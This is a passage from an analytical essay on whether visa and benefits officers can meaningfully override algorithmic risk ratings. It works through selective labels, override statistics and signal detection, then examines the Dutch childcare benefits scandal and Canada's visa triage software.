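Even if the Home Office fixed all of this, the officer still wouldn't know whether the woman from Tunis will go home. Flight 655 was already an airliner, and a better-organised crew could have found that out. The applicant's departure from Britain is in the future, so no document records it yet.

People who make predictions can usually learn from the results, as a weather forecaster does when she finds out the next day whether it rained. But when the officer refuses a visa, nobody learns whether the applicant would have overstayed it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, and the "labels" in the name are those outcomes, not risk ratings. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note the same gap in hiring, where managers never see the good candidates that the software wrongly rejected.

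The gap can be very wide. Take the 100 flagged applicants from the invented example, and suppose the agency doesn't know how many of them would overstay. Officers refuse 60 and admit 40, and 8 of the 40 overstay. The label's precision is 8 per cent if none of the 60 would have overstayed and 68 per cent if all of them would have. The agency's records are consistent with any figure in that range.

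Officers also get one-sided feedback because the outcomes of refused applications are missing. When someone with a visa claims asylum, Home Office teams may review the original decision and tell the officer about any mistake. But a refused applicant who would have kept the rules has no chance to show it. Tuckett observes that it is hard to prove that refusals work, and easier to see where granting visas has led to problems.

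Overturned refusals are a small exception. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the Home Office reversed 4,229 refusals after administrative reviews, in which officials look for casework errors. 391 of these refusals were of applications to study English for up to eleven months, and managers told inspectors that a "very high percentage" of these applicants went on to claim asylum. The officers who first refused them may have noticed something. But the inspectors give no figure, people who win a review may not resemble other refused applicants, and claiming asylum is not the same as overstaying.

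Even among the people it admits to the UK, the Home Office doesn't know how many overstay. It told inspectors that it couldn't produce a reliable estimate and referred them to its last published figures, for the year to March 2020. These cover 1.9 million people whose visas had expired without an extension. Of these, 95.2 per cent left on time, 0.4 per cent left late, and 4.4 per cent, or about 84,000 people, had no matching departure record. The overstay rate was therefore between 0.4 per cent, if everyone in that last group left on time, and 4.8 per cent, if none of them did.

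Departure records depend on passenger data from airlines, ferries and trains, and miss some people who leave through Ireland or on a second passport. A person with an expired visa and no recorded departure appears as a "probable overstayer", even if they have left. One prominent visitor had since appeared in news broadcasts from abroad, so staff knew the visitor had gone home, but they couldn't close the case without a departure record. Another traveller, who lived in Ireland and had never overstayed, received a notice of liability to removal nine months after the visa expired. The Home Office later accepted that this was a mistake. Officers also said they didn't normally hear when someone whose application they had assessed went on to overstay, and that they would find it useful to know.

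### Ratings that feed on earlier decisions

The Home Office doesn't trust its data on overstaying, so it uses other data to decide which applicants need scrutiny. Its current software, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, sorts applications into "complex" and "non-complex" using risk profiles. According to Tuckett, these profiles draw mainly on asylum claims by people who had received visas, and on refusals for false statements, false documents or failure to disclose relevant facts.

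Such refusals partly reflect where officers have looked. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 50 in each group submit a forged document. Officers check 500 randomly chosen files from the first country and 100 from the second. If they catch every forgery in those files, they will find about 25 from the first country and 5 from the second. Applicants from the first country now look five times as dishonest, so the software sends more of them for checks. Those checks find more forgeries, which seem to confirm the rating. The claimants who challenged the streaming tool made a similar complaint about its use of past refusals.

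Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in the current system, and there are reasons to think it is weaker than in the example. A refusal for deception should rest on something an officer found, which makes it better evidence than a hunch. The Home Office reviews each new profile within six months. Asylum claims are also applicants' own actions and don't depend on what officers thought of the applicants. But only people who get into the country can claim asylum there, so the claims provide little evidence about the people whom officers refused.

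### What "high-risk" could be true of

In the invented example, 70 of the 100 flagged applicants would go home. Those 70 flags are wrong if "high-risk" is a prediction that the applicant will overstay, as assumed so far. But the designers wouldn't regard all 70 as malfunctions. They would probably say a flag means only that the applicant belongs to a group in which 30 per cent overstay.

The label makes a claim about a group of applicants, so it can be true whatever one applicant does, and an officer can't verify it from her bank statements. The agency could check it, but only with outcome data that a visa office largely lacks.

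The officer presumably wants to know how likely *this* applicant is to overstay, but the applicant belongs to many groups with different rates. Suppose that 40 of the 100 flagged applicants have visited Britain before and left on time, and that 4 of these 40 would overstay this time, compared with 26 of the other 60. The risk for one of these returning visitors is then 30 per cent based on all flagged applicants, but 10 per cent based only on those who have visited before and left on time. Both figures are correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It seems sensible to use the narrowest group for which there is good data, but if the officer keeps adding details, the applicant ends up in a group of one, with no rate to use.

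The label might instead describe her intention, which is a fact about the present that an interview might bring out. But intentions and outcomes can differ. Charities and lawyers told the inspectors about people who overstayed because of illness, bereavement or poor legal advice, which an applicant may not have foreseen. The current profiles also rest mainly on asylum claims and false documents, and an officer who treats a rating based on these as a forecast of overstaying is assuming something the data don't directly measure.

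To check a risk rating, a visa officer can therefore look for evidence that moves the applicant from the 30 per cent group to the 10 per cent group. This may be enough to change the decision, even though it can't prove the prediction false in advance. But if the rating already reflects the applicant's earlier visits, an officer who lowers the risk again because of them is counting them twice. An officer who doesn't know what went into the rating can't tell whether this is happening, and so depends even more on the software.

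### Following a wrong label in good faith

Suppose the officer trusts the Red rating and refuses the woman from Tunis, who would have gone home. Whether the officer reasoned badly depends on when a person may treat something as a reason for acting, and philosophers disagree about that. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend a knowledge norm, which allows this only if the person knows it is true. Nobody can know something false, so an officer who reasons from "she will overstay" breaks this norm, however careful they are.

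An officer can break this norm without being blameworthy. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of someone who walks to the fridge for milk bought the day before, unaware that a thief has taken it. This person acts rationally on a false belief. Other philosophers prefer a norm of justified belief, which requires only good grounds. By that standard, the officer would have broken no norm if the developers had correctly told the officer that the system was reliable.

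Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that this second norm is awkward for them, because they want to say that something has gone wrong whenever a user acts on a mistaken output. They answer that these systems exist to produce good decisions, and that contrary evidence (a "defeater") would weaken the user's justification. They blame the Vincennes crew for missing readily available evidence, but are more lenient towards a recruiter who had no time to watch the interview.

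Their answer works where someone could have supplied the contrary evidence. In visa work, it is less clear that the officer's belief was justified to begin with. At a precision of 30 per cent, a flagged applicant will probably go home, so the flag alone can't justify believing that she will overstay. It could justify believing that three in ten such applicants overstay, but only if somebody has the data to show it. The visitor rules put the burden of proof on the applicant, so the officer can also refuse her because she hasn't been convincing, without believing that she will overstay. That may satisfy both norms, but she still has to overcome a rating whose grounds neither she nor the officer has seen.

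Rooksby would also ask what the officer did with the information. She discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer had wrongly listed the car as stolen. Even if they couldn't check the listing, it was not an instruction to shoot, and she argues that they may have to answer for how they responded to it. A visa officer who could have interviewed the applicant before refusing her is in a similar but less serious position.

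All of this matters more for blame than for control. An officer might have good grounds for trusting the rating on every file, and so satisfy the justified belief norm throughout a career, without ever catching a wrong rating.

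## What an override achieves without evidence

An officer who can't recognise a wrong rating will still undo some wrong ratings by luck. But according to Premise 3 of the argument against the unverified override, such an officer can't target overrides at the wrong ratings. Elementary probability is enough to prove this premise.

### Why blind overrides miss the errors

Let *Y* stand for whether the applicant would break the conditions of her visa, *L* for her label, and *E* for everything else the officer knows about her, including hunches. P(*Y* | *L*) is the probability that she would break the conditions, given her label. For a flagged applicant, this is the label's precision. P(*Y* | *L*, *E*) is that probability given *E* as well. A flag counts as right if the applicant would break the conditions and wrong otherwise.

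Now suppose that *E* is no help in predicting *Y* to someone who already knows *L*:

P(*Y* | *L*, *E*) = P(*Y* | *L*)

Among flagged applicants, any given *E* is therefore equally common in those who would overstay and those who wouldn't. The officer can choose which flags to override only on the basis of *E* or at random, so any rule will override the same share of correct flags as of incorrect ones, apart from chance variation.

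An officer can know a great deal about an applicant and still be in this position if none of it bears on whether the applicant will go home. But a fact the software has already used can still be useful to the officer. A label has only two values, so it discards most of the information that went into the score. For example, an earlier visit to Britain may have affected the score and still help the officer distinguish between flagged applicants.

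Given records of outcomes, researchers can test whether a group of experts has useful information that a risk score lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score estimates who needs treatment from nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no other useful information, the swaps would improve decisions about as often as they made them worse. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 improved them.

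The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. It ignores blood-thinning drugs, for example. Yet they were right about only 55 per cent of patients, whereas a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent and missed hardly any more of the serious cases. So an officer who predicts worse than the software may still have information that could correct it, and premise 3 applies only to an officer who has no such information.

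### A blind override and an interview

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for visas and 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, would overstay. The label correctly flags 70 per cent of the overstayers, or 1,400 people. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 98,000 applicants, or 9,800 people. Its precision is therefore 1,400 out of 11,200, or 12.5 per cent.

An officer who blindly overrides a tenth of the flags can expect to clear 140 correctly flagged applicants and 980 wrongly flagged ones. In any one batch, the number of correctly flagged applicants cleared would usually be between about 120 and 160. Suppose instead that the officer interviews every flagged applicant, and that the interview clears 60 per cent of those wrongly flagged and 10 per cent of those correctly flagged.

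| | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 1,400 | 9,800 | 12.5% |
| A tenth overridden blindly | 1,260 | 8,820 | 12.5% |
| Overrides after an interview | 1,260 | 3,920 | 24.3% |

Both kinds of override admit 140 overstayers, but blind overrides prevent 980 wrong refusals, while those based on interviews prevent 5,880. To prevent 5,880 wrong refusals blindly, the officer would have to override 60 per cent of all flags and would admit 840 overstayers.

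The interview helps because wrongly flagged applicants are six times as likely to pass it as correctly flagged ones. Among all flagged applicants, the odds of overstaying are 1 to 7. Among those who pass, the odds fall to 1 to 42, or about 2.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all applicants. An interview that cleared 30 per cent of both groups would leave precision at 12.5 per cent, however thorough its questions. Because of the selective labels problem, a visa office would struggle to tell which kind of interview it holds.

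### The best policy for an officer with only a label

Blind overrides leave precision unchanged, but they do change how many people get visas, and that might be worth something. Let *f* be the cost of a wrong refusal, *m* the cost of a wrong admission, and *p* the precision, P(*Y* | *L*). Refusing a flagged applicant costs (1 − *p*) × *f* on average, because the refusal is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Admitting her costs *p* × *m* on average. Refusal is cheaper if (1 − *p*) × *f* is less than *p* × *m*, which rearranges to:

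*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

This is the earlier rule for weighing a visit's benefit against its risk, where *f* is the lost benefit and *m* is the harm of an overstay minus that benefit.

If an officer has no useful evidence beyond the label, *p* is the same for every flagged applicant, and so is the best decision. The officer should refuse them all if *p* is above the threshold and otherwise disregard the flag. In the example, *p* is one in eight, so refusing them all makes sense only if a wrong admission is more than seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. Blindly overriding some of the flags mixes the two policies, so its expected harm is always between theirs.

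The next table gives the total cost of the decisions on the 11,200 flagged applicants, in multiples of *f*, for three views of how bad a wrong admission is. It leaves out the cost of interviews.

| Policy | *m* = 3*f* | *m* = 10*f* | *m* = 50*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone with a flag | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Override a tenth blindly | 9,240 | 10,220 | 15,820 |
| Admit those who pass an interview | 4,340 | 5,320 | 10,920 |
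| Disregard the flag | 4,200 | 14,000 | 70,000 |

In the first column, blind overrides cost less than refusing everyone who is flagged, but only because the office shouldn't have been refusing people for a flag at all. Ignoring the flag would save ten times as much.

The blanket choice can thus matter a great deal, but no officer needs to look at a file to make it. It depends on the label's precision and on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and the agency could settle both once for everybody. Case-by-case discretion adds nothing unless *f* or *m* differs between applicants, as in the hardship cases described earlier.

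### When an officer's knowledge is worth having

The interview has the lowest cost only in the middle column. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a piece of information as the difference between the best expected payoff with it and without it. The paper applies this to people working with AI by measuring how much a person's judgement could add to decisions that already make the best use of the AI's prediction. The judgement may add almost nothing, either because it is unrelated to the outcome or because the prediction already reflects the information behind the judgement.

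If *m* is 10*f*, the best policy costs 9,800*f* without interviews and 5,320*f* with them, excluding the cost of the interviews themselves. This saves 0.4*f* for each of the 11,200 people interviewed, so the interviews are worthwhile if each costs less than that. If *m* is 3*f* or 50*f*, the interviews have no value, even though they separate right flags from wrong ones just as well.

The threshold explains why. When *m* is 3*f*, the office should refuse only people whose risk is above 25 per cent, and even those who fail the interview have a risk of 24.3 per cent. When *m* is 50*f*, it should refuse anyone whose risk is above about 2 per cent, and even those who pass have a risk of 2.3 per cent. In both cases the officer learns something about the applicant, but not enough to change what the office should do.

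Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that for any decision with a finite number of options, a person's information has value if and only if it can move the probability across a boundary at which a different action becomes best. They checked the proof by computer. They then looked for the effect in chest X-rays, using a classifier and five radiologists who had read 500 images for five conditions. They took the majority vote of the other radiologists as the truth. When the threshold for calling a condition present was one half, the readings that improved most on the classifier's predictions also tended to be worth most to the decision, for every radiologist and every condition. When the threshold was five sixths, that link disappeared, and in the cases where a radiologist and the classifier disagreed most, 97 per cent of the radiologists' readings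 were worth nothing to the decision. Both analyses used the same images, readers and classifier, and differed only in how heavily the researchers weighted each kind of error.

Whoever decides how bad each kind of error is therefore also determines whether review seems worthwhile. In the visa example, an agency that regards a wrong admission as more than 42 times as bad as a wrong refusal can correctly calculate that the interviews are worthless. Applicants would presumably consider a wrong refusal worse than the agency does. Shah and colleagues warn that a calculation like theirs will assign too little review to some groups of people if it starts from disputed judgments about how bad each error is.

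These results apply to ideal decision-makers, but real ones can waste good information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, doesn't assume that the advisers make the best use of what they know. It cites work by Balakrishnan and others, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable than the algorithm's, and too little when it isn't.

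### A measure of control

Since a blind officer overrides right and wrong labels at the same rate, the difference between the two rates is a natural measure of control over the label's errors:

control = override rate on wrong labels − override rate on right labels

The share of wrong labels overridden minus the share of right labels overridden is 0 for the blind overrides (10 per cent minus 10 per cent) and 0.5 for the interviews (60 per cent minus 10 per cent). An officer who overrode every wrong label and no right one would score 1. A negative score would mean that the labels were more accurate without the officer's overrides. Medical statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

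The measure covers only one kind of control. An officer who makes exceptions for dying relatives may score 0 and still decide something important. An officer who could have spotted errors but never looked also scores 0, because the measure records only what officers did. It also requires knowing which risk labels were wrong, which is hard to find out because of selective labels.

Overrides are easy for agencies to count, but the count is a poor measure of control. In the example, the interviews lead officers to override 54 per cent of flags. An officer could match that rate by tossing a slightly weighted coin, and would have no control. A 10 per cent rate is just as ambiguous, because the officer would score 0.11 if all 1,120 overrides fell on wrong flags and −0.8 if they all fell on right ones. A very low rate might mean that officers approve whatever the software produces, or that the software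 seldom makes a mistake they could catch. For the same reason, the Red applications that Croydon's officers granted don't show that they overrode the software for the right people.

American bail hearings, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant, provide good evidence on what overrides achieve. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 judges in one city with the algorithm over 37,855 cases. A lenient judge will override many recommendations to detain even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the same share of people as the judge did.

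By this test, 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent could have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random. But the skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so nobody could have told them apart from their override rates alone.

The researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, and how those defendants behaved was a good indication of how the whole group would behave. A visa office might be able to use the same method if it assigned files at random, some of its officers granted nearly every application, and it knew which visitors had gone home.

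### Sensitivity and willingness to override

Signal detection theory, which is used in psychology, makes a distinction similar to the bail study's distinction between skill and leniency. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a signal from noise, from bias, which is how readily they report a signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating errors in the system's output as the signal. Overseers can differ both in how well they detect errors and in how much evidence they want before reporting one. The researchers argue that the theory can also cover unfair outputs, but somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness.

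In the visa example, the signal is a wrong flag. A hit is an override of a wrong flag, and a false alarm is an override of a right one. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher criterion, *c*, means the officer wants stronger evidence before overriding. *d′* is about 1.5 for the interviews and 0 for blind overrides. If the officer blindly overrides nine tenths of flags instead of a tenth, *c* changes but *d′* stays at 0.

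The simpler measure of control is 0 whenever *d′* is 0, but when *d′* is higher, it also depends on how willing the officer is to act. Suppose the interviewer becomes more cautious and overrides only 2 per cent of right flags. On the bell-curve model, the hit rate falls to about 30 per cent and the measure of control falls from 0.5 to 0.28, though the interviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed. Croydon's rule on managers' approval for Red files probably had this kind of effect, because it made overrides harder without changing how easy errors were to see. A drive to get officers to override more often would make overrides more common, but it wouldn't make errors easier to see either.

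*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for people who check AI-assisted work. Applied to flags, it means an officer should override if the evidence is at least *β* times as likely when the flag is wrong as when it is right, where *β* is the number of right flags per wrong flag multiplied by *m*/*f*. In the example there is one right flag for every seven wrong ones, so if *m* is 10*f*, *β* is 10/7, or about 1.4. Passing the interview is six times as likely when the flag is wrong, which is well above this threshold. For an officer with no evidence the ratio is always exactly 1, so the formula again leads to a blanket policy of overriding every flag if *m* is less than 7*f* and none if it is more.

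*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same theory to calculate how much responsibility a person bears for decisions made with a classifier's help. It gives the person and the classifier separate sensitivities, which is useful because a team can perform well when only the classifier can tell the cases apart.

An AI system's advice can also change a person's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those given AI recommendations, which were right 70 per cent of the time, accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without AI help, but were no more accurate and no better at telling real themes from false ones. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their criterion was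 no different. Participants were looking for themes and not for AI mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people catch errors. It does show that two groups can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In a visa office, one group might wrongly refuse more people and the other wrongly admit more.

### Label, score, inputs and independent evidence

An agency that wants its officers to have more control can give them more information. If they see only the label, it can add the score behind it, then the inputs to the score, and finally independent evidence.

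With the label alone, an officer can at best choose the right blanket policy, and only if the agency also discloses the label's precision.

The score lets the officer treat an applicant who scores 71 differently from one who scores 99. Suppose that 2,000 of the 11,200 flagged applicants score above 90, and that 700 of them (35 per cent) would overstay. Of the 9,200 with lower scores, another 700 (under 8 per cent) would overstay. If *m* is 10*f*, the threshold for refusal is about 9 per cent, so the officer should override every flag in the lower band. Doing so clears 87 per cent of the wrong flags and 50 per cent of the right ones, which raises the measure of control from 0 to 0.37.

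But the agency could get the same result without the officer by raising the threshold for a flag to 90. The officer has corrected the label using information the software already had. Measuring what the officer adds therefore requires comparing applicants with the same score, much as Alur and colleagues compared patients with the same characteristics.

An officer who sees the inputs can notice a mistyped date of birth, or a refusal that belongs to another applicant with the same name. The officer may also notice that the formula is crude. The bail algorithm was deliberately simple, and Angelova and colleagues point out that a judge who weighs the same facts differently could in principle do better or worse than it.

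An algorithm can't distinguish between applicants whose inputs are all identical. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) proposes using human judgement to do so. Its method sorts cases into groups whose members a given class of algorithms can't usefully tell apart, then checks whether people's predictions correlate with the outcomes within each group. If the correlation is strong enough, the people must have information that those algorithms can't supply.

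An officer can get independent evidence from an interview, a call to an employer or another line on the same page. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included facts the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. Skilled judges seem to have used these facts well. The researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the first algorithm's inputs, and skilled judges did better than their imitation while unskilled judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the unskilled ones put more on demographic factors such as race. More information therefore makes better decisions possible, but doesn't ensure that an officer makes them.

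A label and independent evidence can together justify a refusal that neither would justify alone. Suppose *m* is 4*f*, so that the office should refuse only people whose risk is above 20 per cent. A flag alone puts the risk at 12.5 per cent. Failing the interview without a flag would put it at about 4 per cent if the interview worked equally well on everyone. An applicant with both has a risk of 24 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in medicine, in which a disease is so rare that neither the doctor nor the AI could be confident enough alone to start treatment.

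This works only if the two sources are separate. Suppose the officer reads a flagged file, notices that the applicant started her job only a month ago, and recalls that this is twice as common among overstayers. The officer doubles the applicant's odds of overstaying from 1:7 to 2:7, a risk of 22 per cent, and refuses her because that is over the 20 per cent threshold. But if the software flags only people who have recently changed jobs, every flagged applicant has a new job, including those who would go home. Knowing about the new job then doesn't help the officer judge whether this flag is right. The applicant's risk is still 12.5 per cent, so the refusal is a mistake.

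Amin and colleagues describe "error correlation neglect", in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. In their mathematical model, this can make an accurate recommendation harmful. If the overlap is moderate, weak AI advice makes decisions worse than no advice. If the overlap is high, either the person or the AI alone does better than the person with the AI's advice. The model assumes that people ignore the overlap. An officer who knew what information the software used could allow for it, but one who sees only the word Red can't, and may take agreement with the software as confirmation when both relied on the same file.

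## What three governments let their officers know

Dutch tax officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims learned that software had rated a claim as high-risk, but not why. Canada's immigration department says it keeps the software's rules and analysis from visa officers. British visa officers could see how software had sorted an application, though many told inspectors they didn't look. How much control the officers had also depended on what other evidence they could consult, how long they had to read it, and what consequences they faced if they disagreed with the software.

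### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, which run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from parliamentary documents.

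The developers compared past applications that were correct with ones that were not. The model used several dozen risk factors and scored an application by adding up points for each one it met. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it scored people without a programmer's instructions. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it scored higher, so two families who differed only in citizenship would have received different scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account didn't make nationality a risk factor, but it is hard to see what else the term could mean.

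The software automatically approved low-scoring applications and selected those with the highest scores for an official to examine. The official had no information about what had raised the score. The tax authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, so the harm began before anyone opened the file. An official who cleared the family could restart the payments but couldn't undo the interruption.

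Officials could get more evidence by asking parents for documents, but they didn't know which documents to doubt. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, and officials couldn't have told them the model's reasons.

A search with no particular target will usually find something. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest family sends in ten documents and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a trivial fault. About 40 per cent of honest families will then have at least one fault. In the Dutch system, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid and stop all future benefits over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution. Officials could also label the parents as fraudsters, however small the error. A reviewer could therefore confirm a high score without testing it, since a missing signature is weak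 evidence of dishonesty.

The tax authorities also had to show that their data-driven methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, and an official who cleared a family added nothing to that total. If parents labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without review, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more simply because they had been entitled to more.

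Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Amnesty International reports that some fell into debt, were evicted or divorced. The government announced compensation of at least €30,000 for each wrongly accused parent, then resigned in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 people had come forward.

The model was only one cause of this, as Amnesty International acknowledges. Harsh recovery rules would have ruined families who came under suspicion in some other way, and officials also discriminated without software. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had been guilty, they would have made up at most 2.5 per cent of the people investigated. Telling officials why a score was high would have helped some families, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the Dutch model as their case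 study for a redesign that gives officials evidence against a score. But this information would not have reduced the amount a family had to repay over a missing signature.

### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examined the department's official impact assessment of the system and a technical review by Canada's National Research Council.

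The software is a decision tree that sorts applications by complexity. In routine cases it also approves the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether she can pay for her trip and will go home. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Every application still goes to an officer, who checks for security and criminal concerns, makes the final decision and can reopen the question of eligibility. The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. According to the impact assessment, officers don't know the rules the software applies or the results of its analysis.

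Das and colleagues interpret this secrecy as a way of insulating officers' judgement from the algorithm. The department itself gives that reason for another system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes it as a tool for risk assessment units. The department uses the patterns to choose applications for further verification but doesn't share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide those applications. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing for the immigration minister, explains that a two-step process guards against officers refusing an application "simply because it was flagged".

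On paper, the Canadian system answers much of the argument against the unverified override. An officer who refuses a visitor has no risk label to defer to and must find the reasons in the application. The tree can only err by wrongly approving an application. The department also sends officers some of the applications the tree would approve, for a full review. If the officers don't know which applications these are, their reviews are a blind test of the tree.

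An officer can still infer part of the tree's output, because an application that arrives with its eligibility undecided is one the tree didn't approve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants should be refused, and the tree approves 400, including 4 of those 100. Of the other 600, 96 should be refused. That is 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all applicants, so the file's arrival is weak evidence against the applicant. IRCC seems to worry that officers will make too much of this, because it teaches them that a lack of automatic approval doesn't mean they should refuse.

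The tree may also reproduce the habits of earlier officers. The National Research Council noted that refusals made up a small share of the data used to build it, which suggests that it was built from officers' past decisions rather than from what visitors did after they arrived. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. This helps auditors but not visa officers, who never see the explanation.

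### Two minutes and a spreadsheet

Hiding a label from officers does little for their judgement if they have no time to exercise it. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application.

The average may combine very different review times. If 60 per cent of files needed only a half-minute check because the software had already approved eligibility, and the rest took four minutes, the average would be 1.9 minutes. That would be less alarming than two minutes for every file, but four minutes is still very little time to review bank statements, an employer's letter and evidence of family ties.

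Officers may not be starting from those documents anyway. Since 2018 the department has used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses applications into a spreadsheet. Das and colleagues report lawyers' concerns that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version, and that standard refusal templates produced reasons with little connection to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, a summary can affect the decision by leaving out evidence such as a letter from the applicant's employer.

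Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case where the reasons for a refusal had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He thought this raised doubts about whether anyone had really reviewed the application. But an officer may just have written the reasons elsewhere and saved everything at once.

Moayyed believes that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file has a high-risk flag. But she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. This is roughly what you would expect if the department does keep most flags from officers, although officers may not write down everything that influences them.

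The Toronto study also covered applicants' experiences. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and sorted them by topic. Three of the 42 topics, with about 5 per cent of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. People traded guesses about how much money was enough or whether an American visa would help. One poster described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for it, and an officer refused him partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel".

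These posts are good evidence that applicants can't tell how the department judged them, but they can't show what officers saw or whether hiding the analysis made decisions fairer. They also expose a gap in the department's account. According to IRCC's *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025), the department began sending officers' notes with some refusal letters in July 2025. But an officer who never saw the software's analysis can write a complete and honest note that leaves out how the file reached the officer. Yameena Ansari, a third lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The department could disclose the classification to applicants after the decision without compromising the officer's independence.

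### The scientist who wired control panels

In February 2026 the same department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian lawyer, recounts the case from the *Toronto Star*'s reporting. The refusal letter said her duties didn't match the work experience she was claiming, and it listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, and programming. She had never done any of this work or claimed to.

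The letter included a disclaimer that generative AI had helped process the application and that an officer had verified everything it generated. According to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, haroldbasset's summary of the *Star*'s report, the department insisted that a human officer had made the final decision and that generative AI had no part in it. Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have made that decision. He requested a reconsideration, and the department reopened the file.

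The department's answer could be accurate without addressing the problem, because an officer who relies on a false summary will make a wrong decision even when deciding alone. Powell's column does not suggest that Adé's documents were unclear. An officer could have checked the description of her job by reading the application, which is not possible with a forecast that someone will overstay. An officer did check it, according to the department, yet the error remained.

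This was a single case, in a different immigration stream from visitor visas, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But it raises a question about the department's rules. In the briefing from that February, IRCC told the minister that it didn't allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but it also listed "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it was using. Both statements can be true if the summaries have nothing to do with applications, or if the department doesn't regard a summary as support for a decision. The first explanation is difficult to reconcile with Adé's letter.

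### Britain's routing tool

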